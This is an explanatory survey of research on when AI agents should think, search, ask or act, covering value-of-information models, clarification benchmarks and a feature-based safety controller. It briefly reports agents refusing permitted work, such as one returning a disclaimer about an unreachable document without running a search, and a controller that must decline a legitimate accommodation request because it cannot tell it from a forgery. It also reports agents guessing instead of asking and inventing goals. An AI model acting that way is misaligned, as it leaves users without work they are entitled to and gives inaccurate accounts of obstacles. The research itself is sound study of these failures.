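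The one-step rule works well when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Callaway and colleagues describe a case where the rule fails. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and failing to evacuate a city that is hit would do great harm. One simulation may never make her confident enough not to evacuate a city, but two or more might. Greedy test selection failed on the two genetic markers for a similar reason.

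They propose having the program learn to estimate the value of computation. The benefit of thinking longer lies between the benefit of one more computation and that of perfect information, so the program learns from practice how to weigh the two. They tested it on a prediction task in which it gained 1 for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. It scored 20% higher than the one-step rule on average, and at most about 5% below the best possible policy.

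Deciding how long to think also takes thought. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) shows that finding the best division between planning and acting can take appreciably more work than solving the original problem. The agent would then have to decide how long to spend on that question, and so on without end. In Lin's example, a Mars rover plans while a sandstorm approaches. Planning uses power, and the storm may damage the rover if it plans too long without taking shelter. Lin therefore uses the one-step rule, recalculated at every step so that the rover can still decide to think more later.

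Rough methods can still be useful. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a language-model agent with an explicit step for choosing which work is worth doing next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, the agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

### Pricing a search or a test

A language-model agent usually has more than one option, such as reasoning further, searching for a document, running a test, or giving its answer. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied whether such agents weigh the effort of getting more information against their own uncertainty. Their method estimates how likely the relevant possibilities are, then puts those probabilities in the agent's prompt and lets it reason about what to do. All the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

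The first task is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent knows the probability for each box. It can choose a box immediately or check one first. Checking multiplies its final reward by a discount factor γ. The best policy is to choose the most likely box if its probability is above γ and otherwise to check it. With a probability of 0.6, for example, the agent should choose immediately if γ is 0.5 and check if γ is 0.8.

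Across 100 puzzles, the model followed the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. It did so 20% of the time with the probabilities but no reasoning, and 23% of the time with reasoning but no probabilities. The 23% is unsurprising because the best policy depends on the probabilities. The low rate without reasoning suggests that the model needed to work through the comparison explicitly.

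In the second task, the agent answers obscure factual questions and may search for a document first. Searching multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The agent should search if this factor times its chance of being right after searching is at least its chance of being right now. Always searching gave 57.8% accuracy, so with a factor of 0.5 the agent should search only if it is less than 29% sure of its current answer.

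The model's stated confidence was useless for this comparison at first because it differed from the model's accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues fitted a correction on separate questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points. They then gave the agent the corrected confidence.

The third task is closer to ordinary programming. The agent must load a data file and answer a question about its contents, but it sees only the file's name. It does not know which character separates the columns, which character marks quotations, or whether to skip a header row. It can test one of these properties at a time, or run code based on its best guess and see the result. Each test reduces the reward by one factor, and each code run reduces it by another. The set had 2,000 tasks, with 1,400 for training and 300 for the final evaluation.

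A small separate model learned to predict the three properties from the file name and got each one right about 67% of the time. This was about as accurate as possible, because Ding and colleagues chose the formats partly at random. If the three properties are independent, the best guess gets all three right about 30% of the time.

Whether an agent should guess depends on how much running code reduces the reward compared with testing. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9. One agent tests all three properties and then runs its code. Another runs its code on a guess and tests everything only if that fails. If running code reduces the reward about half as much as one test does (a factor of about 0.95), guessing first has an expected reward of 0.74 and testing first 0.69. If running code reduces the reward as much as four tests do (a factor of about 0.66), guessing first has an expected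 reward of 0.42 and testing first 0.48.

Ding and colleagues also trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with and without the estimated probabilities. The table shows the average reward after all discounts.

| Task and agent | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, prompted | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Factual questions, prompted | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files, prompted | 0.229 | 0.240 |
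| Data files, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, both the prompted agent and the trained one always tested something before running code, whatever the penalties for each action. Training had taught the agent a fixed habit, even though its training data contained the link between file names and formats. With the probabilities, the agent ran code before testing more often when the penalty for running code was low.

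The gains are small, about 3% to 5%, except on the box puzzle. The comparison of prompted agents on data files is also a little unfair, because the agent with probabilities benefited from a predictor trained on 1,400 examples. The two agents trained by reinforcement learning had access to the same data, so the 0.009 difference between them is better evidence for the method.

### Learning when enough is known

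An agent can also learn when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to follow a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decide, after each answer, whether to stop and move to a diagnosis. A different model then made the diagnosis from the conversation so far, and the researchers measured how often it was right.

Liu and colleagues train the model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. They point out that a model trained on conversations that stopped at a good moment may learn the wrong rule, for example that long conversations should end. To make each pair, they found a question whose answer raised the diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the conversation ending there "terminate". They then replaced that question with one that kept the success rate below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".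 Because the two versions have the same length and the same history up to the last exchange, the model has to attend to what the patient just said.

GPT-4o generated the training conversations, which covered more than 1,100 diagnostic problems, and wrote an explanation for each label. There were about 1,950 paired conversations. Adding earlier stages of conversations, labelled "continue", brought the training set to about 4,780 examples. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained model, with the same model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen examples, and with stopping after a fixed number of questions.

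CaRT had a higher diagnostic success rate than stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to its average, and it stopped at the decisive answer more often than the other models. The untrained model rarely stopped, however much the patient had revealed. The model trained on random examples became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, almost regardless of its content. On skin diseases, which were not in the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, but the untrained model and the model trained on random examples both did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

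The pairs seem to matter more than the explanations. On 51 conversations with a decisive answer and their 51 altered versions, the untrained model made the right choice 57% of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 85% without explanations, but only to 66% with them. Liu and colleagues argue that explanations still improve what the model learns internally, because a simple classifier using the model's internal state got 77% of held-out cases right with explanations and 65% without. That test set had only about 30 conversations, too few to confirm this. In their other tests, explanations improved the timing of stops.

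Liu and colleagues applied the same method to thinking. A model working on a competition mathematics problem can stop and give an answer after each stage of its reasoning. They trained it on 2,000 problems, using earlier stages of the same solutions as the "continue" examples, and tested it on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It scored higher than the untrained model while generating less text.

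In the medical version, the labels depend only on whether the diagnosis would be right. The model learns when the evidence is sufficient, but it isn't given the price of a question, so the price can't affect when it stops. Ding and colleagues' agent weighs the remaining uncertainty against a stated price. A doctor choosing between one more question and an expensive scan would need to judge both whether the evidence is sufficient and whether reducing the remaining uncertainty is worth the price.

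### Acting before learning how things work

An agent can also stop too early by never looking for information at all. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) had language-model agents move a simulated robot arm to a target. In the altered version of the task, the controller added the same hidden offset to every command. An agent could detect this fault only by moving the arm and measuring where it ended up.

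InfoSeeker prompts the agent to plan some actions only to test its assumptions, summarise the results, and then plan the task. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 80% of the altered tasks. The best of four other methods, which had scored 100% with a sound controller, succeeded on 6%. InfoSeeker still did better when the other methods warned agents that something might be wrong. On a block-stacking task with an unknown starting inventory, it reached 62%, while the best of the other methods reached 28% with such a warning.

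The improvement was uneven. With GPT-4o, InfoSeeker reached only 22% on the altered arm, against 12% for the best alternative, and it did worse on a harder stacking task than an agent that simply kept replanning. Fang and Ke acknowledge that the benchmark is small and that they designed its tasks by hand.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that ordinary training can make this problem worse. They placed agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games without giving them a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each one discovered within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% before reinforcement learning that rewarded only finished tasks, and 18.8% afterward. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% without special training.

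They then alternated ordinary training with sessions that rewarded discovery. The resulting Qwen3-4B agent completed 79.5% of tasks when given a chance to explore before each one, and 77.2% without a separate exploration phase. The agent trained only on tasks completed 73.9% without prior exploration. When agents trained only on tasks failed, they often repeated an action that had already failed and never recovered from an error. The alternately trained agents recovered in about 20% of such runs.

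When Ye and colleagues limited exploration to ten steps, the agent that used the resulting notes succeeded less often than it did without any. Good's theorem rules this out for an agent that uses information correctly, but a language model can be misled by partial notes. The success rates also don't account for the resources used in exploring, and the training rewards discovering a cupboard even if no task will involve it.

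### Thinking when only looking would help

Simulation helps a Go program because the rules it already has determine what follows from each move. But if a robot arm has an offset that the agent's model leaves out, every simulation will leave it out too. Thinking cannot distinguish cases that look the same given the agent's information. Once the agent has made the best use of that information, further thinking has negative value because it uses time and computation without improving the decision.

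*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking in agents as relying too much on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use essential outside feedback. The reasoning models in its experiments consistently relied more on their own simulations than on signals from the environment. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), models such as DeepSeek-R1 often did this by writing out a whole series of actions with imagined results, instead of taking one action and waiting for the real result.

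Thinking longer cannot answer a question that is missing a necessary premise. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much on such questions as on well-defined ones, and that the extra text did not help them identify the gap. Many flagged the problem early but did not commit to that judgement, and kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without extended reasoning gave shorter answers and identified the gap more readily. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 tried to fill in missing premises itself instead of asking for them. When a question had no stated goal, it sometimes made one up and solved for it.

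These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Some of the models noticed that something was missing but still had difficulty, because they also had to treat asking or looking as a better next step than more reasoning.

Cutting reasoning short would not supply a missing fact. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a rule that reads an agent's reasoning as it is produced and decides when the agent should act. The training labels show whether acting at that point would lead to the same action as reasoning to the end. On shopping and science tasks, the rule used less reasoning than letting the agent finish, and it had a higher success rate than most fixed limits on reasoning. However, if the full reasoning leads to a wrong action because a fact is missing, an agent that stops early and takes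 the same action makes the same mistake with less reasoning.

Reasoning can also prevent unnecessary searches. With reasoning, the model's search rate on Ding and colleagues' factual questions fell from 98% to 61%, and its average reward rose from 0.244 to 0.283. An agent that compares reasoning with looking for information needs to treat them as separate kinds of effort. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which applies Russell and Wefald's theory to agents that operate graphical interfaces, does not count every tool call as a computation, because a tool may return information, change something in the environment, or both.

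*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that relied on reasoning when it should have searched. The question required a one-word answer from a particular version of an online document. The agent wrongly reasoned that it could not reach the document and returned a disclaimer without running a single search. A search would have shown whether the document was available.

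## A purchasing agent that can search, ask or keep working

An agent ordering a machine part may know every supplier's price and delivery time but not how long its company can wait. The right supplier may be different if the limit is ten days rather than forty, and the agent's instructions don't give the limit. The records of earlier orders may contain it. If they don't, the agent has to ask the manager who assigned the purchase.

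Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search the records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the limit, such as calculating each supplier's full price with delivery. Unlike the off-switch game, which assumed that human feedback carried no penalty, their model penalizes every question, and the manager is available only some of the time.

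### How long to keep searching

In each period, the agent can run one search or finish one unit of other work. The manager is available with probability a and can then answer one question, even while the agent works. The purchase is complete once the agent has the limit and has finished the other work. The agent tries to minimise the total of four costs: w for each period until completion, c for each search, κ for interrupting the manager with a question, and η for the time the manager spends answering.

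Write p for the probability that the records contain the limit, and α for the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p · α · (1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p · (1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability of k failures followed by a success, and the denominator is the probability of k failures. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the values are:

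| Failed searches | Probability that the records contain the limit | Probability that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

For an agent that has finished its other work, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which the agent sends its question. The other is the number after which it stops searching while the question is waiting. If the manager is away and a question is already pending, another search is worthwhile only if

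q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the answering cost η and an expected wait of 1/a periods, at a cost of w each. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, it saves 3, so the agent should search as long as the probability of success is above 1/30. The table shows that the probability stays above this threshold until the fifth failure.

The threshold for asking also depends on κ. With the same numbers, the agent asks at once if an interruption costs up to about 1.6, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. At a cost of 60 it searches six times before asking, although it would stop searching after five if a question were already pending. The extra search is worthwhile because a success also saves the cost of interrupting the manager, which is already spent once the agent has asked.

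### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to bother the manager, since it can make itself useful in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose the records contain the limit with probability 0.5 and one search always finds it if it is there. A search costs 0.1, the other three costs are 1 each, and the manager is available half the time. The average total costs are then:

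| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search first if it has nothing else to do, and ask at once if it has one unit of work left. Searching takes up the first period, so an agent that searches first and finds the limit still needs another period for the work. This happens half the time and adds 0.5 periods on average. An agent that asks at once can do the work while it waits for the manager's answer. It needs the extra period only if the manager is away and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time and adds 0.25 periods on average.

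The busy agent therefore makes more demands on the manager, who has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Being able to withdraw a question has a similar effect. In the example, the busy agent keeps searching after it asks, and withdraws the question if it finds the limit first. In systems that don't allow this, asking ends the search. Asking at once would then cost 4.00 on average, and the agent would do better to search first, for 3.60. Allowing withdrawal reduces the lowest possible average cost to 3.55, but the manager again answers 75% of the time instead of 50%.

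The saving in this example is tiny, and the best first move changes only if p is in a fairly narrow range (0.42 to 0.525 for the extra work). The increase in how often the manager has to answer is more general. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. A company that rates its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore penalise some of the best behaviour.

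### Several agents, one manager

The manager may be overseeing several purchases, each with its own agent. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately and answering the waiting question with the highest score is always optimal. This includes scores based on how urgent the purchase is and how likely a search is to succeed.

The counterexample has three tasks with no other work left and a manager who is always available. Delay costs 4 per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The records contain the answer with probability 0.75 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, and one search shows whether it is there. A search costs 0.01, interrupting the manager costs 0.05, and getting an answer costs another 0.05. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice for the manager's first answer.

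| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – | 7.260 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 | 8.935 |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A. Once C joins them, the manager should answer B, although nothing about A or B has changed. C always needs the manager, so it matters how soon A and B are finished. If the manager answers A while B's agent searches, the search fails 90% of the time, and C then waits behind B. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, C waits behind A only 25% of the time. A fixed score for each request therefore can't give the right choice in both cases.

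The whole problem can be solved exactly only when there are few tasks, because each added task multiplies the number of possible situations. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest achievable cost for each task with its own manager, and for each pair of tasks sharing one manager. A pair's shared cost minus the sum of its two separate costs is the extra cost of sharing. For example, suppose the manager is available half the time and two tasks, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, can only wait for answers. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy estimates future cost by adding up all the separate costs and pairwise extra costs. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

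The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack an answer. In the three-task example, one answer leaves at most two tasks without one, and the policy correctly starts with B. If no remaining search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks. They varied the amount of other work, the manager's availability, the chance that a search would succeed, the cost of searching and the urgency of the tasks. They compared each policy with the exact optimum.

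| Policy | Average excess cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the prices of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from treating each task sensibly on its own. Taking the other tasks into account saved only another 1.1% on average in these small cases, but it saved 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

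### The same choices with language-model agents

In a second study, the language model gpt-6.1-sol carried out the purchases. For each one, it had to find four suppliers' current quotes in a list that also contained outdated ones, calculate the full costs, and choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. A search returned six documents, which included the delivery limit only if the search had succeeded. Any other documents were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for different purchases. A script played the manager.

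Each policy handled ten sets of four purchases in each of four settings. The records contained the limit with probability 0.3, and a search found it 80% of the time when it was there. The table shows average costs.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without prices of sharing | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
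| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The bottom row shows why sharing the manager matters. A first search succeeds with probability 0.24, and a success saves a lone agent about 4.5 in waiting and answering, so the search is worth 1.08 on average, less than its cost of 1.5. The agents never searched without the prices of sharing, but they searched 3.6 times per set when those prices were included, because each success also freed the manager for someone else's question. The saving in this setting averaged 11.2%, close to the model's prediction of 9.4%, but it varied widely over the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

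The language model made no mistakes in its extractions, calculations or choices, and it always recognised whether a search had succeeded. But the policies, rather than the model, decided when to search or ask, using probabilities that the researchers supplied.

### What the model takes for granted

The calculations assume that the agent system knows p, α and a. On 144 of the four-task cases, errors such as halving p or shifting a by 0.2 raised the pairwise policy's average excess cost only slightly, from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but it reached about 10% in individual cases. When the system underestimated the manager's availability, the policy that ignored sharing did slightly better.

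In the model, the manager's answers are also always correct, but real answers can mislead. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of computer-using agents with simulated users, 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. The users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. The agent had passed with the original request, which it handled without asking.

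Successful searches are likewise always correct, and the agent always notices them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. The researchers planted solutions in the environments of language-model agents. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, every model found the solution in over 90% of runs but used it in at most 6.3%.

In the model, searching can lower the payoff by using time and money, but it never removes an option. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents in an artificial world where searching can remove one. An agent may read records and then travel back in time once, but whatever it has read stays true. As with Costello's match, the check itself can do the damage, because reading the wrong record can make permanent the fact the agent needs to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other AI models read that record in a quarter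 to three quarters of episodes. Reminding them at every record prevented most of these mistakes for all but the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini.

The purchasing agent in this example never acts on a guess. A real agent could order from a supplier with free cancellation and let the manager correct the order, which might be better than searching or asking.

### Why the most informative question may not be the best one

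Many clarification methods rely on expected information gain instead of calculating losses and benefits in this way. Like the rule that Lin and colleagues describe, they ask whenever the expected gain is above a set threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, trains a model to generate questions with a high expected gain. Using information gain is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do.

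That is also its weakness. Suppose the purchasing agent doesn't know which of four equally likely colours the manager prefers, and choosing the right one is worth 0.1. The agent also estimates a 10% chance that the part is urgent. Using a slow supplier would save 2 if the part is not urgent but lose 50 if it is, so without more information the agent pays for the fast one.

| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
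|---|---|---|
| Which colour? | 2 bits | 0.075 |
| Is it urgent? | 0.47 bits | 1.8 |

The colour question removes four times as much uncertainty as the urgency question, but the answer about urgency is worth 24 times as much. If asking costs 0.5, the agent should ask only about urgency. Requiring each question to remove a minimum number of bits of uncertainty can't give that result, because any minimum low enough to allow the urgency question also allows the colour question.

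*SAILOR* (2026), a system that asks users for the missing numbers in optimisation problems, uses a compromise that multiplies each question's information gain by a weight that grows with the importance of the missing number. In the standard setting, the weight runs from 0.5 to 1 if importance runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the colour question would still come first, with a score of at least 1 against at most 0.47.

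Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate the payoffs directly. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the answers to each candidate question, and asks the best question only if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which had to be retuned for each task and penalty.

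Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, ran the same agent with both rules on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version was about as accurate but asked considerably more questions. They also tested the option that Wang and colleagues leave out, which is to let users correct a wrong answer afterwards. With this option, the agent that calculated the value of information asked less and relied on corrections, while other methods asked more. But the value-of-information agent calculates only one question ahead, so it could miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

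How often the two rules disagree depends on how unequal the stakes are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, compared them on 2,000 partly completed interviews with simulated patients who had one of nine diseases. In 11.4% of these, the question that most reduced uncertainty was not the one that most reduced the expected harm from a wrong diagnosis. Language models trained to ask the harm-reducing questions missed 4.6% of severe diseases, while models trained on information gain missed 6.5%. The harm-reducing models asked only 0.14 more questions per patient. A version that counted all mistakes as equally bad missed 6.9%, so the improvement came from weighting mistakes by severity. When only one question was allowed, the information-gain model missed slightly fewer severe cases than the harm-reducing model.

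An answer can also be useful because it changes what the agent is authorised to do, even if the agent learns nothing about the world from it. For example, a purchasing agent may be sure which supplier is best and still need approval to spend the money. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts this change in authorisation as part of an answer's value.

### How well language models choose

Recent tests suggest that language models left to decide when to ask questions ask too few, and often about the wrong things. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or made unclear three to five essential details in each. The agents could discover these gaps by working on the task but could fill them only by asking a simulated human. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

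| Model | Database, all details given | Database, must ask | Programming, all details given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These pass rates understate how well the models ask questions, because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had asked about each gap independently at that rate, it would have covered all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions. It solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

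Searching never fills the gaps in that benchmark, so it cannot show whether an agent asks when it should have searched. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests both searching and asking. Its agents operate a simulated phone with a record of 3,051 past events. A user might ask for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow. The agent can work out the restaurant from past bookings, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

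Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user knew, while the other models asked for 11% to 26%. Between 23% and 40% of the models' requests were unnecessary. Sometimes the agent didn't notice there was a choice to make and kept the travel dates the app had filled in. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning but then decided to guess. With more of the user's history, it was better at inferring preferences but asked for fewer of the details that the history could not supply.

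*PersonaCUABench* covers newer models. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

Success rates can hide this behaviour. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents chose items on websites for users whose requests were ambiguous. In 69 of 78 successful runs reviewed, the agent had picked the right item without establishing which one the user meant. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that when the task description was replaced by "xxxx", GPT-5.6-Sol still acted instead of asking in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated shop, 81.3% in a household and 36.7% in a science laboratory.

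Telling models to ask more helps, but it makes them less selective. Ning and colleagues added a step before each task in which the agent had to identify gaps in the request and ask about them. Claude Sonnet 5 then asked for 85% of the details that only the user knew, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. The share of its requests that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. It sent the user 1.13 more messages per task, or about eight for each additional success. The extra messages would be worthwhile for booking flights but probably not for choosing a playlist.

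## A language-model controller that cannot tell permitted requests from forbidden ones

An office assistant may receive two requests under the same policy, one for help arranging an accessible meeting and one for a forged doctor's letter. It should help with the meeting and refuse the forgery. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study a controller that decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline or assist, after which the model writes the reply. The controller receives only a few features from inside the model, not the request itself. If these features are the same for both requests, it has to treat both the same way.

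### What the controller sees

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. Li and Shen trained sparse autoencoders that have 16,384 patterns and use 64 at a time. A sparse autoencoder feature is the strength of one of these patterns, which is zero for most text. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as a particular topic, which makes features attractive for monitoring a model.

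In the main tests, the controller receives only whether each of two features is on or off, so its input is always one of four codes: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Li and Shen ranked the candidate features by how much each one, used alone, improved the choice of response on 144 training situations, and kept the top two. Like greedy test selection, this ranking undervalues features that are informative only together.

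### Three sources of avoidable loss

Every reply gets a loss between 0 and 1 that reflects both safety and quality, and lower is better. Li and Shen compare four levels of risk, which is the average loss. The table shows them for a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and a controller with 16 on/off features. The increases are rounded separately.

| How the response is chosen | Average loss | Increase |
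|---|---|---|
| Best choice given the full situation | 0.338 | – |
| Best possible rule on the features | 0.398 | 0.060 |
| Best rule of the permitted kind | 0.444 | 0.047 |
| The rule that training produced | 0.466 | 0.022 |

The increase of 0.060 is the information gap. If the gap is zero, Li and Shen call the features decision-sufficient, meaning that the controller can choose as well from the features as from the full situation, even if the features leave out many other details.

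The 0.047 gap arose because this test required the probability of each response to be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Such a rule cannot express "assist if exactly one of these two features is on". If turning on either feature raises the probability of assisting from 0 to 1, turning on both would raise it to 2. With four equally likely codes and two responses, every rule of this kind would be wrong half the time, while a lookup table would always be right. Letting the rule use pairs of features reduced the gap to 0.007, and letting it use groups of three removed it.

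The remaining 0.022 comes from imperfect fitting, which better training or more data may fix. In a separate experiment with the same features, this gap averaged 0.130 with 16 training situations and 0.020 with 72. It fell to zero with all 144, but the rule had then trained on every situation in the test.

Neither repair affects the information gap. Write z for a code and a for a response. The two lowest risks are:

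R(full situation) = E[ minₐ loss(a) ]

R(features) = Σ_z P(z) · minₐ E[ loss(a) | z ]

The controller could pick the best response every time if it saw the full situation. Because it sees only the features, the best it can do is give each code the response with the lowest average loss over all the situations that share that code. A larger network or longer training cannot improve on this, and neither can choosing at random, because the average loss of a mixture is never below that of its best component. To do better, the controller needs an input that separates the merged situations, such as another feature, a finer reading of the same features, or the request itself.

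Developers cannot tell from a poor score which repair a controller needs. In the Qwen test, a perfect rule would have removed a little over half of the avoidable loss, but no amount of training would have removed the rest.

### Two requests with one code

The meeting and the forged letter come from the tests on SmolLM2, another small open-weight model. Under the policy, the assistant was to help people write respectful messages about accommodations, ask if the request was unclear, and decline to fabricate medical documents. One user wanted a polite acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. The other wanted a forged clinician's letter to get approval without a review. Both requests produced the code 00. The losses are based on human ratings.

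| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

If the two requests are equally common, a controller that knows the full situation assists with the legitimate one and declines the forged one, for an average loss of 0.050. A controller that has only the code does best by declining both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The additional loss of 0.2625 falls entirely on the person with the legitimate request, since declining is the right response to the forger in either case.

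The best shared response depends on the mix of requests. If more than four in seven are legitimate, assisting with both kinds has a lower average loss than declining both, although the model then writes the forged letters too. Asking is never the best shared response here. This may partly be because each test ends after one reply, so the raters judge the clarifying question without an answer from the user. In a real conversation, the answer might help the model tell the two kinds of request apart, though a forger has a reason to lie.

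Looking seems more promising than asking, because only the controller lacks the missing fact. The language model that writes the reply already has the full text of the request. A feature that distinguished these two requests would be worth up to 0.2625 per request.

### Three situations that conflict only as a group

An auditor who compares every pair of situations that share a code can still miss a conflict, as Li and Shen show. In their example, each situation has two perfect responses and one that is completely wrong.

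| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is right for A and B, assisting for A and C, and declining for B and C. Every pair passes the check, but no response is right for all three.

The controller could choose its response at random. Its regret in a situation is how much worse it does on average than the best response there. In A, its regret is the probability that it declines, in B the probability that it assists, and in C the probability that it asks. These three probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3. Choosing each response with probability 1/3 makes the regret exactly 1/3 in every situation, so 1/3 is the smallest possible worst-case regret.

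With three responses, an auditor never has to check groups of more than three situations. If no response is best in every situation in a larger group, the auditor can pick, for each response, one situation where it is not the best. Those situations, at most three, already have no best response in common. Li and Shen use Helly's theorem, a result about overlapping convex shapes, to prove that the same limit holds when the auditor tolerates some regret.

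Their example is constructed. They found a real pair of Qwen2.5 features that merges three situations of this kind, but they assigned the losses by hand. They also searched for a natural example with measured losses and found one promising candidate, but the conflict disappeared when they retested it with new paraphrases, new replies and different scoring prompts. It is unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice.

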